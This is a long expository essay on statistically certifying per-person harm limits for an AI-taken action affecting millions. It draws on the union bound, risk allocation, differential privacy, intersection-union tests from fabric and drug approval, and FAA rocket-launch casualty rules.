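The 459-run test needs one world model that contains everybody, and sometimes no such model exists. Ten network operators might each refuse to share a model of their own million customers, or a verifier might hold a separate mathematical proof for each patient who uses a medical device. Nobody can then observe whether at least one person in the whole population is harmed, so the verifier has to add up the individual bounds. Without information about how the harms overlap, no formula can give a tighter bound than the sum (as long as it is below one), because the harms might never coincide.

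But the union bound only has to sum over the separate models. Each of the ten operators can test directly whether any of its own customers are harmed, with a limit of 0.1% and a certificate error of 0.1%. That takes 6,905 harm-free runs per operator, and the union bound then gives a 1% limit for the whole region with a 1% certificate error. The total number of runs grows with the number of models, and reaches 20.7 billion only when every person has a separate test.

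The direct test also doesn't show who bears the risk. A clean record of 459 runs contains no names, so a woman can't learn from it what the action might do to her, and a court can't learn whether the danger falls on one neighbourhood.

Strict individual limits can take much less work to certify by proof than by simulation. For a quantity that follows a normal distribution, keeping the chance of crossing a boundary to 1% requires a safety margin of 2.3 standard deviations, and keeping it to one in a billion requires 6.0. Making the limit ten million times stricter therefore makes the margin only 2.6 times as large. This advantage comes entirely from knowing the shape of the distribution far out in its tail, where there are usually no data. Ord and colleagues' warning about tiny probabilities derived from possibly faulty arguments applies fully here.

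### Sharing out a risk budget

Control engineers face this choice whenever a plan has to satisfy many conditions together. A joint chance constraint requires all the conditions to hold at once with at least a given probability. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) gives the example of a small automated aircraft that has to avoid storms and no-fly zones throughout a flight. Its passengers set the total risk they will accept, and the planner looks for the cheapest route within that limit.

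The planner has to search through many routes, and the joint probability for each is an integral with no closed form. Ono and colleagues therefore use the union bound, which engineers usually call Boole's inequality, to split the total risk into a bound for each condition. Each bound becomes a safety margin that the planner can calculate directly.

They calculate that splitting the budget wastes little of it when failures are independent. With a budget of 1%, the true risk is about 0.99%. They expect little waste in most practical problems too, because an aircraft that hits one obstacle usually does not hit another.

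Giving every condition the same share causes a larger loss. Ono and colleagues compare this to a racing driver who keeps the same distance from the wall all round the track. A good driver goes close at the corner, where it saves time, and stays well away on the straight, where going closer would gain nothing. Their planner sets the shares and the route together, a method called risk allocation.

They tested it on a vehicle crossing a square with a randomly placed obstacle, with a 1% limit on the chance of failure. The table gives averages over 100 placements. They measured the failure rates afterwards, in a million simulations each. Cost measures how hard the vehicle has to steer and accelerate.

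| Method | Chance of failure | Cost | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.022% | 0.726 | 0.4 seconds |
| Optimised shares, route fixed in advance | 0.95% | 0.672 | 25 seconds |
| Optimised shares, with steering corrections | 0.96% | 0.666 | 55 seconds |
| Optimising against 100 sampled outcomes | 12.4% | 0.635 | 42 seconds |

Dividing the risk budget equally across all moments of the trip made the vehicle about 46 times safer than required. Most of the budget went unused because the vehicle was far from the obstacle for many of them. Optimising the shares used nearly the whole budget and lowered the cost by 7–8%. That saving is modest given the 46-fold margin, and it took at least 60 times as much computing.

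The method in the last row picked a route with no failures in its 100 samples, but the routes it picked went on to fail 12.4% of the time. A route chosen beforehand with that failure rate would get through 100 samples about twice in a million attempts. The planner's routes got through because it had fitted them to those samples. The 459 runs in the direct test must therefore be fresh, like those in the final test of a switching plan.

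Risk allocation is still in use. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) replaces a joint constraint with individual ones in the same way, with the shares chosen while the controller is running. Opinions differ on how overcautious this splitting is. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019), a survey, cites work showing that Boole's inequality can be too cautious even with independent constraints and the best possible shares. This is compatible with the small loss that Ono and colleagues calculate, because the loss grows with the total risk allowed. Many independent risks that add up to 1% give a joint risk of 0.995%, but if they add up to 50%, the joint risk is only 39%.

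At larger budgets, it can be worth working with the joint event itself. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) does this and achieves a better trade-off between cost and safety than a method based on Boole's inequality. It also notes that an optimal policy may sometimes violate its safety constraints on purpose. This is reasonable for a robot with an agreed risk budget but more troubling when people could be harmed, because a promise that nobody will be harmed is already broken after the first injury and gives the system no reason to prevent a second.

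Giving people unequal shares raises a similar difficulty. Suppose 10,000 of the ten million people use ventilators at home. The verifier could split half of the 1% budget among them, allowing each a risk of one in two million, and split the other half among everyone else, allowing each about one in two billion. An action whose dangers fall mainly on ventilator users would be much more likely to meet these limits than a uniform limit of one in a billion. But the verifier would then be officially allowing the most vulnerable people a thousand times as much risk as their neighbours because they are harder to protect. The obvious safeguard is a separate cap on each person's risk. The unequal split also doubles the length of a test by simulation, to about 41 billion runs, because the strictest limit determines how many runs are needed.

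### Differential privacy

One field already sets a per-person tolerance according to the size of the population and uses it in practice. Differential privacy is a method of publishing statistics, or training AI models, on personal data while limiting what the result reveals about any individual. It usually works by adding random noise. The standard definition compares what would be published with and without one person's record. For every set S of possible outputs,

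P(output in S, with her record) ≤ e^a × P(output in S, without it) + d,

and the same holds with the two cases exchanged. The field writes ε and δ for a and d, but neither is the ε or δ of the grid example. The number a limits how much her record can normally shift the odds. The number d is the failure parameter. As Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, explain, what the output reveals about her presence stays within the limit set by a with probability at least 1 − d. The failure parameter therefore acts as a harm limit for one person, with exposure as the harm.

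Suppose the keeper of a database with n records picks one at random and publishes it in full. Each person's chance of exposure is 1/n, so this satisfies the definition with a = 0 and d = 1/n. Somebody loses all privacy every time, even though a is as low as possible and d looks small. This is the grid example in which every run harms someone. *Differential Privacy* (2014), a paper on choosing the parameters, calls such procedures "blatantly non-private" and concludes that d must be far below 1/n. *A Bias-Accuracy-Privacy Trilemma for Statistical Estimation* (2023) uses the procedure's usual name, "name-and-shame", and explains that researchers use it to show which values of d are meaningful.

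Dwork and Roth call values around 1/n "very dangerous" because they permit publishing the complete records of a few people. They allow that sacrificing a few people's privacy may sometimes be defensible, since a society might weigh the harms and benefits and accept it. But they point out that unusual people may be the ones who need privacy most. Differential privacy is meant for those who reject this tradeoff.

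The standard advice follows from the same arithmetic. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, recommends a d much smaller than 1/n, so that even in the worst case the expected number of people exposed is far below one. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) describes two common conventions, which are to set d to 1/n raised to some power greater than one or to a value as small as those used in cryptography. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) says there is still no agreed threshold.

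The US standards institute NIST went further in its draft *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, in which Near and Darais (2023) advise setting d very small compared with 1/n, and preferably avoiding this definition altogether. Some newer variants limit the whole distribution of what an output can reveal, which rules out publishing a record outright. Analysts often convert these guarantees into a pair (a, d) for comparison, and in the draft Near and Darais consider d = 0.00001 reasonable for that purpose in most cases. NIST published the final version, by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), in March 2025.

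The same d can therefore be alarming or harmless, depending on the mechanism behind it. The 2020 US census counted about 331 million people, and the Census Bureau reported its guarantee at d = 10⁻¹⁰. Even if each person had that chance of exposure, the chance of exposing anybody would be at most 3.3%. At d = 0.00001, the same worst case would expose about 3,300 people. But the bureau used one of the newer variants, so the worst case can't occur at either value.

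According to *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's language model of that name guarantees a d of no more than 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, enough for about 12.7 billion such sequences. If all of them count, the limit on d is about 1.4 times 1/n, which is in the range that Dwork and Roth warn about. Any reassurance therefore has to come from the training method, which adds normally distributed noise. *How to DP-fy ML* explains that this kind of noise doesn't fail by releasing whole records. Google's researchers also prompted the model with the openings of about a million training passages and found no memorised continuations.

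VaultGemma's guarantee also applies to each sequence rather than each person, and a person may have written many sequences. *How to DP-fy ML* shows that a guarantee of a = 2 and d = 10⁻²⁴ for one example weakens to a = 40 and d = 0.0000047 for a person who contributed twenty examples. A verifier that certifies a limit for each household would have to do a similar conversion before promising anything to the household's members.

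In this field, dividing the failure parameter by the population raises the other parameter only modestly, because the designers choose the noise and can prove how it behaves. In an example from Near and Darais, the same protection can be stated as a = 1.45 with d = 0.01, or as a = 4.39 with d = 10⁻²⁰. The failure parameter d shrinks by a factor of 10¹⁸, while a only triples. A verifier that relies on simulation would need 10¹⁸ times as many runs for the same improvement.

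Very small values of d do make the results harder to interpret. The census figure at d = 10⁻¹⁰ was a = 19.61, which on its own would allow an attacker to tell almost perfectly whether a given person's record was used. Terada and colleagues calculate that the guarantee behind it is much stronger. Against an attacker who accepts a 1% false alarm rate, it protects as well as a = 4.25 with no failure parameter.

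### Compared with doing nothing

A promise that nobody will be harmed has to be about harm that the action causes. Among ten million people, somebody dies every day whatever the grid does, so no action affecting that many people could come with a promise that covered all harm.

ARIA's sample specification therefore counts only harm that occurs in a run with the action but not in the same run without it. This excludes background deaths, as long as they are the same in both versions. Testing the specification's limit of one in ten thousand directly would take about 46,000 pairs of runs, or 11 processor-days.

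In a detailed simulation, the people harmed when an action is taken often differ from those harmed without it. Suppose three people die on the region's roads on an average day, and rerouting the power changes the timing of enough traffic lights to change who meets whom at each junction. Paired simulations with and without the rerouting then have different accidents and different victims, even if the roads are exactly as dangerous as before. In about 95% of the pairs, at least one person dies with the rerouting who survives without it. The rerouting fails the specification by a wide margin, although it has raised nobody's risk.

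Comparing the two overall probabilities doesn't fix this. If three people die on an average day and their deaths are independent, the chance that somebody dies is already 95%. An action that killed ten more people on average would raise it to nearly 100%, an increase of only five percentage points. Once the population is large enough for some harm to be almost certain, additional harm barely changes the chance that somebody is harmed.

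Differential privacy avoids the problem by comparing probabilities one person at a time. In Dwork and Roth's example, a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and a smoker's insurance premiums rise as a result. The study has made him worse off, but it would have reached the same conclusion without his data, so taking part did him no additional harm. Their promise covers only that additional harm, and they say it is not a promise of "unconditional freedom from harm".

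For the grid, the equivalent is a limit on how much the action raises each person's probability of harm compared with the AI doing nothing. The reshuffled traffic passes because nobody's risk has changed. An action that moves a dangerous outage from a thousand ventilator users to ten others would probably save lives, but it fails because it raises the risk to those ten. Whether to allow it anyway is a question of fairness, which no choice of N or δ can settle. A limit on added risk is also harder to test by simulation than a limit on total risk, because a small increase is hard to distinguish from the effects of everything else that might happen to the same person.

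A guarantee that nobody will be harmed can still be true of an action that reaches millions if its only dangers are rare failures that affect many people at once, or if it can harm very few people. Otherwise, the average person's added risk has to be around one in a billion, which is the risk of living through five minutes of an ordinary day on the road figures above. A regulator worried about disasters could instead limit the probability of a specific one, such as an outage that leaves a thousand ventilator users without power. A large population alone doesn't make that event almost certain, and 459 runs without such an outage are enough to show that its probability is below 1%.

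## Fabric testing and the all-or-nothing certificate

A regulator who gives up on the promise that nobody will be harmed can still ask for the all-or-nothing certificate, a single verdict that all ten million people are within their individual limits. Because the certificate is issued only if every person's test passes, each test can use the full 1% error allowance, and the chance of a false certificate is still at most 1%. This argument comes from the inspection of upholstery fabric.

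### Nine standards for one fabric

In *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, a report that led to a 1982 paper in *Technometrics*, Berger (1980) considered a buyer who must accept or refuse a fabric after measuring samples of it. His example used nine standards from the American Society for Testing and Materials. The fabric needed a breaking strength of 50 pounds, a tear strength of 6 pounds and a surface that lasted 15,000 cycles of abrasion. It could shrink by at most 5% or stretch by at most 2%. Four standards covered how well the colours survived water, light, dry rubbing and wet rubbing, and the last covered flammability. A fabric that fails any one standard is unacceptable, however well it does on the others.

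The buyer's risk is the probability that the buyer accepts a bad fabric, and it corresponds to the certificate error δ. The producer's risk is the probability that the buyer refuses a good one.

Berger's method is to test each standard separately at error rate δ and accept the fabric only if it passes all nine tests. He suspected that anything so simple could not be new, but he hadn't found it in the literature. His proof that the buyer's risk stays at or below δ, with no division among the tests, is short:

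1. Suppose the fabric is bad. Then it misses at least one standard, say the one for fire.
2. The buyer accepts only if all nine tests pass, so accepting this fabric requires the fire test to pass.
3. The fire test wrongly passes such a fabric with probability at most δ, so the buyer accepts it with probability at most δ.

If the fabric misses other standards too, more tests have to wrongly pass it before the buyer accepts it, which can't make acceptance more likely. The proof makes no assumption about how the nine measurements depend on each other. Berger thought a realistic joint model of them would be very hard to write down, since some are counts, others are continuous and several are probably correlated.

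Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. The set of bad fabrics is the union of nine sets, one for each standard a fabric can miss. The buyer accepts a fabric only if its test results are in the intersection of the nine sets of passing results.

### Why the tests cannot be looser

Requiring nine passes may look needlessly strict. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021), which describes software for planning experiments with several outcomes, notes that if two independent tests should both fail, the chance that both wrongly pass is δ², or one in 10,000 when δ = 1%.

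But the buyer doesn't know how many standards a bad fabric misses, and the worst case is a fabric that misses only one. *Hypothesis Testing*, a set of lecture notes, has a version of the example with two standards: a mean breaking strength above 50 pounds and a probability above 95% of passing a flame test. The buyer could check the second standard by burning 90 samples and requiring all of them to pass. If a fabric always passes the strength test but has exactly a 95% chance of passing each flame test, only the flame tests can reject it, and the buyer accepts it 0.95^90 = 0.99% of the time.

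Berger proved that the largest possible buyer's risk is exactly δ under four conditions:

- Each standard is one-sided, meaning that it sets a minimum or a maximum but not both.
- The chance of passing each test depends only on the quality it measures, apart from background quantities that have no standard of their own.
- A fabric exactly on the borderline passes that test with probability δ.
- As the quality improves, the chance of passing approaches certainty.

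The limit on shrinking and stretching doesn't meet the first condition, because a fabric can't keep getting further from both ends of a fixed range, so its chance of passing may never approach certainty. The buyer's risk is still at most δ but may be lower.

Berger also used a theorem from Lehmann's *Testing Multiparameter Hypotheses* (1952) to show that, under somewhat stricter conditions, the method accepts good fabric at least as often as any other non-random rule that keeps the buyer's risk within δ and never refuses a fabric because one of its measurements improved. The method therefore minimises the producer's risk among these rules. The extra conditions are, roughly, that each measurement approaches its best possible value as the true quality improves, and that better quality makes good sets of results more likely. Independent t-statistics, the usual measure for testing an average,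 satisfy the second condition.

No rule that lets strength make up for a failed flame test can keep the buyer's risk to δ. Suppose a buyer overlooks a slightly poor flame result because the fabric is very strong. To be consistent, the buyer must also accept the same flame result from any stronger fabric. A fabric that is borderline for fire and excellent in every other way will then pass more than δ of the time.

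### Generic drugs

The method became important in the approval of generic drugs. A manufacturer must show that its copy is bioequivalent to the brand-name drug, meaning that it delivers nearly the same amount of the active ingredient into the blood. The ratio between the two drugs' averages must usually lie between 80% and 125%. The manufacturer runs one test to rule out a ratio below 80% and another to rule out a ratio above 125%, each at an error rate of 5%, and must pass both.

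A single ratio needs little correction for multiple tests, because it can't be both too low and too high. But regulators normally look at both the peak concentration and the total exposure over time, which makes four tests. Berger's argument allows all four to be run at 5% each. *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets* (Berger and Hsu, 1996) uses this argument to simplify and unify the theory of these trials. Because the standard is two-sided, the usual procedure need not be the best one, and the paper derives a more powerful test than the one then in US and European guidelines. *Intersection-Union Tests* (Berger, 2016), a lecture on the method, adds other medical uses, such as finding the lowest dose of a drug that works and the highest that patients can tolerate.

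The same reasoning applies when a new drug has to succeed on several measures. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, gives the example of a migraine treatment that must relieve both the headache and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. The two tests need no correction because the trial succeeds only if the drug passes both. If success on any one of ten independent measures were enough, an ineffective drug would succeed about 22% of the time, even with a 2.5% error rate for each measure.

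### One verdict on ten million people

The same reasoning applies to the grid action, with ten million harm limits in place of the nine standards. If Ana is over her limit, a certificate that everyone is within the limit is false. The verifier can issue it only if Ana passes her test, and the probability of that is at most 1%. If a million other people are also over the limit, they must all pass too, so the probability of a false certificate is still at most 1%. The verifier can therefore use the one-person test of 4.6 million runs for everybody, without the union bound.

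The worst case is again a single failure. If the woman on the home ventilator is just over the limit and nobody else faces any danger, her test is the only one that can stop the action, and the certificate is wrong almost exactly 1% of the time.

Some statisticians would nevertheless loosen the individual tests. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) restates Berger's result and cites a proposal to raise the error rate of each test, to compensate for how often good candidates fail at least one. Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022) make a similar argument to the FDA in *Comment on “Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials”*. If a drug affects neither of two independent measures and must pass a test on each, testing at 2.5% approves it only 0.0625% of the time. Testing each at 15.8% would raise that to 2.5% and make a good drug much more likely to pass.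 They accept that the right adjustment depends on how the tests are related.

Their calculation covers a drug that fails on both measures. A drug that clearly relieves headaches but does nothing for the other symptom would pass the looser tests 15.8% of the time. The FDA rejects the looser tests because it wants reliable evidence on each measure separately.

With ten million people, the looser rule gives almost no protection to a single person in danger, because it controls the error only when everyone is in danger. If everybody is exactly at the limit and their harms are independent, one run harms ten people on average, and the chance that it harms nobody is about 1 in 22,000. A single harm-free run is therefore more than enough to rule out that situation at the 1% level. But if the ventilator user has a risk of one in a thousand and nobody else has any, the action would pass this one-run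 test 99.9% of the time.

### Publishing the names

The saving disappears if the verifier publishes a list of the people who passed. Suppose 1,000 of the ten million people have harms just over the limit, and the harms are independent. Each of the 1,000 passes a test with a 1% error rate about 1% of the time, so the list will contain about ten of them and has a 99.996% chance of containing at least one. An all-or-nothing certificate would be wrong only if all 1,000 passed.

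Berger's proof works because any one dangerous case can block the verdict. When the verifier instead lists the people who pass, Ana's failure removes only Ana, and Ben can still pass by luck even if he is over the limit. Each person over the limit adds another way for the list to be wrong, so the verifier needs the union bound again, unless the regulator will tolerate some wrong names.

A verifier can switch from one promise to the other without noticing. Suppose the test fails because of Ana alone, and the verifier removes her and certifies the other 9,999,999 people. If it would have removed anyone who failed, it is publishing a list, even though the result looks like a single verdict on a slightly smaller population. To leave Ana out and keep the single verdict's weaker requirement, the verifier has to exclude her before the runs begin.

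Whether a list or a single verdict is more useful depends on the decision that follows. Niehaus and colleagues use the example of a drug tested on women and men. Approving it for women depends on evidence that it works for women, not on evidence that it works for men, so approval for each sex is a separate decision. A list suits this kind of action, which can go ahead for some people and not for others. Rerouting power through a shared network happens to everyone in the region or to no one, so a single verdict suits it better.

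### Where the population size returns

The all-or-nothing certificate controls the buyer's risk without reference to N. The producer's risk, which here is the chance of refusing an action that is safe for everyone, grows with each person who could fail the test. The FDA notes that if a good drug has an 80% chance of passing each of two independent tests, it passes both only 64% of the time. It advises caution about requiring more than two such tests, and a certificate for ten million people requires ten million passes.

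The zero-harm rule requires 4.6 million runs in which none of the ten million people is harmed, or 46 trillion trials without a harm. If harms are independent and everyone has the same risk, a 99% chance of passing requires the expected total number of harms to be about 0.01. Each person's true risk per run then has to be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is 4.6 billion times below the limit. By the road figures used earlier, a person faces that much risk in about 60 microseconds of an ordinary day.

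The requirement is so severe because passing the test proves more than the individual limits. If no run harms anybody, the verifier has shown, at the 1% level, that the chance of harming anyone at all is below one in a million. That is 10,000 times stricter than the guarantee that this chance is below 1%, though the certificate promises only the individual limits. If every harmful run harmed the whole region together, the extra people would make no difference, and a population with risk at a tenth of the limit would pass 63% of the time, just like one person.

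Allowing some harmful runs solves most of this problem. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) covers experiments in which a change to a product must not worsen any of several measures. It proves that a rule requiring every measure to pass needs a correction only for the chance of refusing a good change. In the grid, if each of the ten million safe people fails with probability at most one in a billion, the union bound guarantees that they all pass together with at least 99% probability. The chance of wrongly passing someone over the limit can stay at 1%.

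Solving those two conditions numerically, for people at a tenth of the limit, gives the shortest test for each population:

| People covered | Harmful runs allowed per person | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 11.6 million |
| 1,000 | 10 | 20.1 million |
| 10 million | 18 | 30.6 million |
| 8 billion | 24 | 38.1 million |

In the test for ten million people, someone at the limit has 30.6 harmful runs on average and a 1% chance of having 18 or fewer. Someone at a tenth of the limit averages about three, and the chance that they have 19 or more and block the certificate is about 0.8 in a billion. The chance that any of ten million such people blocks it is therefore at most 0.8%, however their harms overlap.

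At one microsecond per person per run, this takes 9.7 processor-years. Passing the same population under the simultaneous guarantee requires 75.2 million runs, which take about 24 processor-years. The certificate takes less computing time because the strict one-in-a-billion standard applies only to its wrongful refusals, whereas for the list it must apply to wrongful passes too.

### When one person blocks the certificate

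A per-person limit is meant to rule out any action that puts even one person over the limit, including an action that might benefit ten million people. If Ana's risk is over the limit, the action violates the specification, however safe her neighbours are. Anyone who objects that their safety can outweigh her danger wants a limit on average or total risk, and the specification should state that limit instead.

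This reply is convincing when Ana is over the limit, but the test can also reject an action that complies. If she is at half the limit and everyone else is much safer, she will have 19 or more harmful runs about one time in five. If twenty people were at half the limit, with independent harms, at least one of them would block the certificate about 99% of the time, even though the specification allows the action. In practice, an action needs to keep everyone well below the limit to pass.

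Refusing a certificate can also do harm, for example if the grid operator wanted to reroute power to prevent a larger blackout. The operator can use the verifier's records to see whose count of harmful runs blocked the certificate and how high it was. Someone with 19 harmful runs may well be within the limit, whereas someone with 30,000 has a risk of about one in a thousand. The operator could deliver a battery to that person before switching, then submit the revised action for a new test. If the operator plans for two attempts from the start, with an error allowance of 0.5% each, the length of each test rises only from 30.6 million runs to 33.4 million, with 19 harmful runs allowed.

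Regulators sometimes approve a product that fails one of its tests. Pfizer's vaccine Prevnar 20 targets 20 types of pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. According to *Expanded Recommendations for Use of Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccines Among Adults*, a report from a US vaccine advisory committee, the immune response met the criterion for comparison with older vaccines for 19 types but missed it for type 8. Houck (2021) records in the FDA's approval summary, *Summary Basis for Regulatory Action*, that the review committee recommended approval for all 20. Experts can reasonably judge that a near miss on one type matters less than protection against the rest. A grid regulator could make the same judgement about Ana, but that would grant an exception to her limit, and the 1% error rate would no longer apply to the decision.

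A less drastic way to reduce one person's power to block is to issue a few separate verdicts. If the region is divided in advance into ten districts of a million people, and each can go ahead without the others, a failure in one needn't stop the other nine. The verifier then divides the 1% error allowance by the number of verdicts, ten, rather than the number of people. To have a 99% probability of passing all ten districts when everyone is at a tenth of the limit, it needs 38.0 million runs and can allow 20 harmful runs per person. That is about a quarter more runs than a single verdict requires and half as many as a list of names requires.

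## Rocket launches: one limit per person and one for the whole public

US law allows a commercial rocket launch only if no member of the public faces more than a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty, which is the harm limit from the running example. It also caps the total risk to the public at 0.0001 expected casualties per launch, so 10,000 identical launches at that cap would harm one person on average. A small enough bound on this total would also certify that every individual is within the one-in-a-million limit.

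### What the law covers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches, and section 450.101 of its regulations sets the limits. The eCFR's *Safety criteria*, the government's online text as of August 2026, gives these figures for each launch:

| Group | Highest risk to one person | Highest expected casualties |
|---|---|---|
| The public | 1 in a million | 0.0001 |
| Staff of neighbouring operations | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 |

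Casualties include deaths and injuries serious enough to need hospital treatment. The limits cover harm from debris, toxic gas and distant blast waves. For an orbital rocket, they apply from liftoff until it reaches orbit. Re-entry has its own identical limits, so a capsule that goes up and comes back is allowed the full risk during launch and again during re-entry.

The public total excludes people in aircraft. Instead, the operator must keep the probability that dangerous debris hits an aircraft to no more than one in a million, however many people are aboard. At that limit, an airliner carrying 300 people could add up to 0.0003 expected casualties, three times the limit for the rest of the public.

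### From a failure to a casualty count

The FAA's *High Fidelity Flight Safety Analysis* (2024), a guide for operators, builds the total from one failure and one populated place at a time. Take a coastal town of 2,000 people, with invented numbers:

1. The rocket has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during the seconds when its debris could reach the town.
2. A failure produces 100 dangerous fragments, each with a 1 in 500 chance of landing in the town, so 0.2 fragments land there on average.
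3. A fragment that lands in the town has a 1 in 100,000 chance of harming any given resident, so it harms 0.02 residents on average.

Multiplying these gives 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.02, or 0.000004 expected casualties. The operator does the same for every type of fragment, every failure and every populated place, including roads and ships, and adds the results. It divides the town's total by the town's population to find the individual risk, which is two in a billion. The highest individual risk anywhere must be no more than one in a million.

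Dividing by the population gives an average, which can hide one person's high risk, like that of the ventilator user grouped with 9,999 safe neighbours. Under the FAA guide, operators therefore calculate the risk separately for each type of shelter, so that people outdoors aren't averaged with those inside concrete buildings. Close to the launch pad, they also draw a line on the map where the individual risk reaches one in a million, and control or evacuate the area inside it.

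Adding up the risks from individual fragments uses the union bound. The sum can overstate the total risk because two fragments could hit the same person, but this is acceptable because the aim is only to show that the risk is below the limits. An operator may even assume that a fragment harms everyone in the place where it lands. If the launch still meets the limits, the operator can skip the injury calculations.

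### How the two limits interact

The expected number of casualties is the sum of everyone's individual risks, however the harms overlap. A hundred people at the individual limit therefore reach the collective limit. If 1,000 people share the risk equally, each person's risk can be at most one in ten million. For staff of neighbouring operations, it takes only 20 people at their individual limit to reach the collective limit.

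Each resident of the coastal town faces a risk 500 times below the individual limit, but 25 such towns along the route would together reach the collective limit. The grid action exposes ten million people to a risk of one in a million each, so the expected number of casualties is ten, which is 100,000 times the collective limit for a launch. To meet that limit, the average risk per person would have to fall to one in 100 billion.

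The individual limit is still needed alongside the collective one. On its own, the collective limit would allow a single fisherman to bear a risk of one in 10,000, a hundred times the individual limit, as long as nobody else was in danger.

Wilde (2019) explains in *FAA Proposed Consequence Protection Criteria for Flight Safety Systems and Flight Abort* that the FAA wants harm to the public from spaceflight to remain rare. He notes that its limits amount to less than 1% of the annual risk that US pedestrians accept, both individually and collectively, which supports the size of the limits. Two limits are needed because the collective limit keeps casualties rare, while the individual limit stops an operator from concentrating the danger on a few people.

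The risk of casualties also depends on the number of launches. According to Walsh's *FAA Proposes Streamlining Commercial Space Licensing*, the FAA authorised 204 commercial space operations in fiscal 2025 and forecasts up to 4,288 over the next ten years. If each of those 4,288 operations carried the maximum risk allowed for the public as a whole, the expected number of casualties over the decade would be about 0.43. Someone exposed to the maximum individual risk from 100 launches a year would have about a one in 10,000 chance of becoming a casualty that year.

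### One bound that certifies everybody

Since no probability is negative, Ana's risk can't be larger than the sum of everybody's risks:

pᵢ ≤ p₁ + … + p_N = expected casualties.

Suppose a verifier shows, with a 1% chance of error, that an action causes at most 0.000001 expected casualties. If that bound is correct, no person's risk exceeds the limit of one in a million. The verifier has made only one statistical claim, so it can list all ten million people as within the limit without dividing the 1% error allowance among them.

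A bound on the chance that anyone is harmed would also limit the risk to the whole public, and it is easier to meet. But expected casualties can be added up, so an operator can calculate them separately for each town and each failure, without modeling how harms in different places overlap.

This method requires an extremely small total. The legal limit of 0.0001 on the total guarantees only that nobody's risk exceeds one in 10,000, so launch operators still need the separate individual calculation. For the grid, a total of 0.000001 would mean an average risk of one in ten trillion. If everybody in the region were at a tenth of the individual limit, the total would be one expected casualty, which is a million times too high, even though each person's risk would meet the specification. The method suits actions that can reach very few people, such as a launch over empty ocean.

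### When one accident harms thousands

Estimating the total by simulation can also go badly wrong. Suppose ordinary debris from a launch causes 0.00005 expected casualties, half the legal limit, by harming one person at a time, and one launch in ten million drops a fuelled stage on a full stadium, harming 5,000 people. The stadium accident adds 0.0005 expected casualties, so the true total is 0.00055, more than five times the limit.

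A verifier that simulates a million launches has about a 90% chance of never seeing the stadium accident. In that case it would count about 50 casualties, estimate the total at 0.00005 casualties per launch and pass the launch. The usual formula would put the error at about 14% and give no sign that most of the risk was missing. If the accident occurred once in the simulation, the estimate would jump to about 0.005, nine times the true total. Getting within about 10% of the true total would require seeing roughly 100 stadium accidents, which would take about a billion simulated launches.

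A test of one person's limit doesn't have this problem, because each simulated run can add at most one to that person's count of harms. If Ana is in the stadium, her risk from the falling stage is one in ten million, however many people are sitting around her.

The number of runs needed to bound the total depends on the worst accident that could happen. If one run can harm at most M people, the expected number of casualties is at most M times the chance that anyone is harmed. To show that the total is at most L, a verifier that sees no harm therefore needs

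n ≈ M × ln(1/δ) / L

runs. It can't manage with fewer unless it knows more about the accidents, because all the danger might come from one event that harms M people. With L = 0.0001 and a certificate error of 1%:

| Most people one run can harm | Harm-free runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 46,000 |
| 5,000 | 230 million |
| 10 million | 460 billion |

Certifying the grid's individual limits through the total would require L = 0.000001 and 46 trillion harm-free runs, while the person-by-person test with the union bound requires 20.7 million. Avoiding the union bound therefore makes sense only when the verifier can calculate most of the total instead of estimating it by counting casualties in simulations.

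### How operators get by with a few hundred simulations

Launch operators calculate most of the risk. They start their simulations from a failure and work out where the debris would land. They then fit a smooth curve to the landing points and use it to calculate the chance of a hit in each town, so they don't need a simulated fragment to hit somebody. Finally, they multiply that chance by the probability of the failure.

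The FAA guide describes 300 to 500 simulated trajectories as typical for each class of fragment. It suggests a sample of at least 30 impacts for rockets that hit the ground intact, which can contribute a lot of the risk. Operators who count landing points in grid squares instead of fitting a curve may need tens of thousands of trajectories to get enough points near the edges. A three-dimensional count for aircraft at the edge of a debris cloud is likely to take millions of trajectories.

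The difference shows how much the estimated risk depends on the choice of curve. A few hundred points give little information about a town far from the centre of the pattern, so the estimate there depends mostly on the curve's assumed shape. The guide warns that an explosion can throw debris into a ring, which a bell-shaped curve would describe badly. For such patterns, it recommends combining simpler curves or counting directly.

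Simulating more trajectories can't correct a wrong failure probability, which Wilde identifies as typically the largest source of uncertainty in estimates of public risk. Even the most reliable expendable rockets had failed about 1% of the time. New rockets from experienced manufacturers failed on about 30% of their first launches, and those from inexperienced ones failed about twice as often. Expected casualties are proportional to the failure probability, so an operator who assumes 15% when the true figure is 30% will report half the real risk.

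The regulation requires a statistically valid analysis whose results are consistent with, or more cautious than, those from past accidents, tests or more detailed methods. The FAA's *Guidance Statement on Flight Safety Analysis Methodology Descriptions* (2023) adds that operators should normally discuss their method's biases and uncertainties, ideally with numbers.

### The rule on high-consequence events

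Under a separate rule, the operator assumes that a particular failure has happened and calculates the expected casualties from it, leaving out the probability of the failure. For the coastal town, this is the 0.000004 expected casualties divided by the failure probability of 0.001, or 0.004. That exceeds the threshold of 0.001, so the launch fails this test, although the town uses only 4% of the collective limit.

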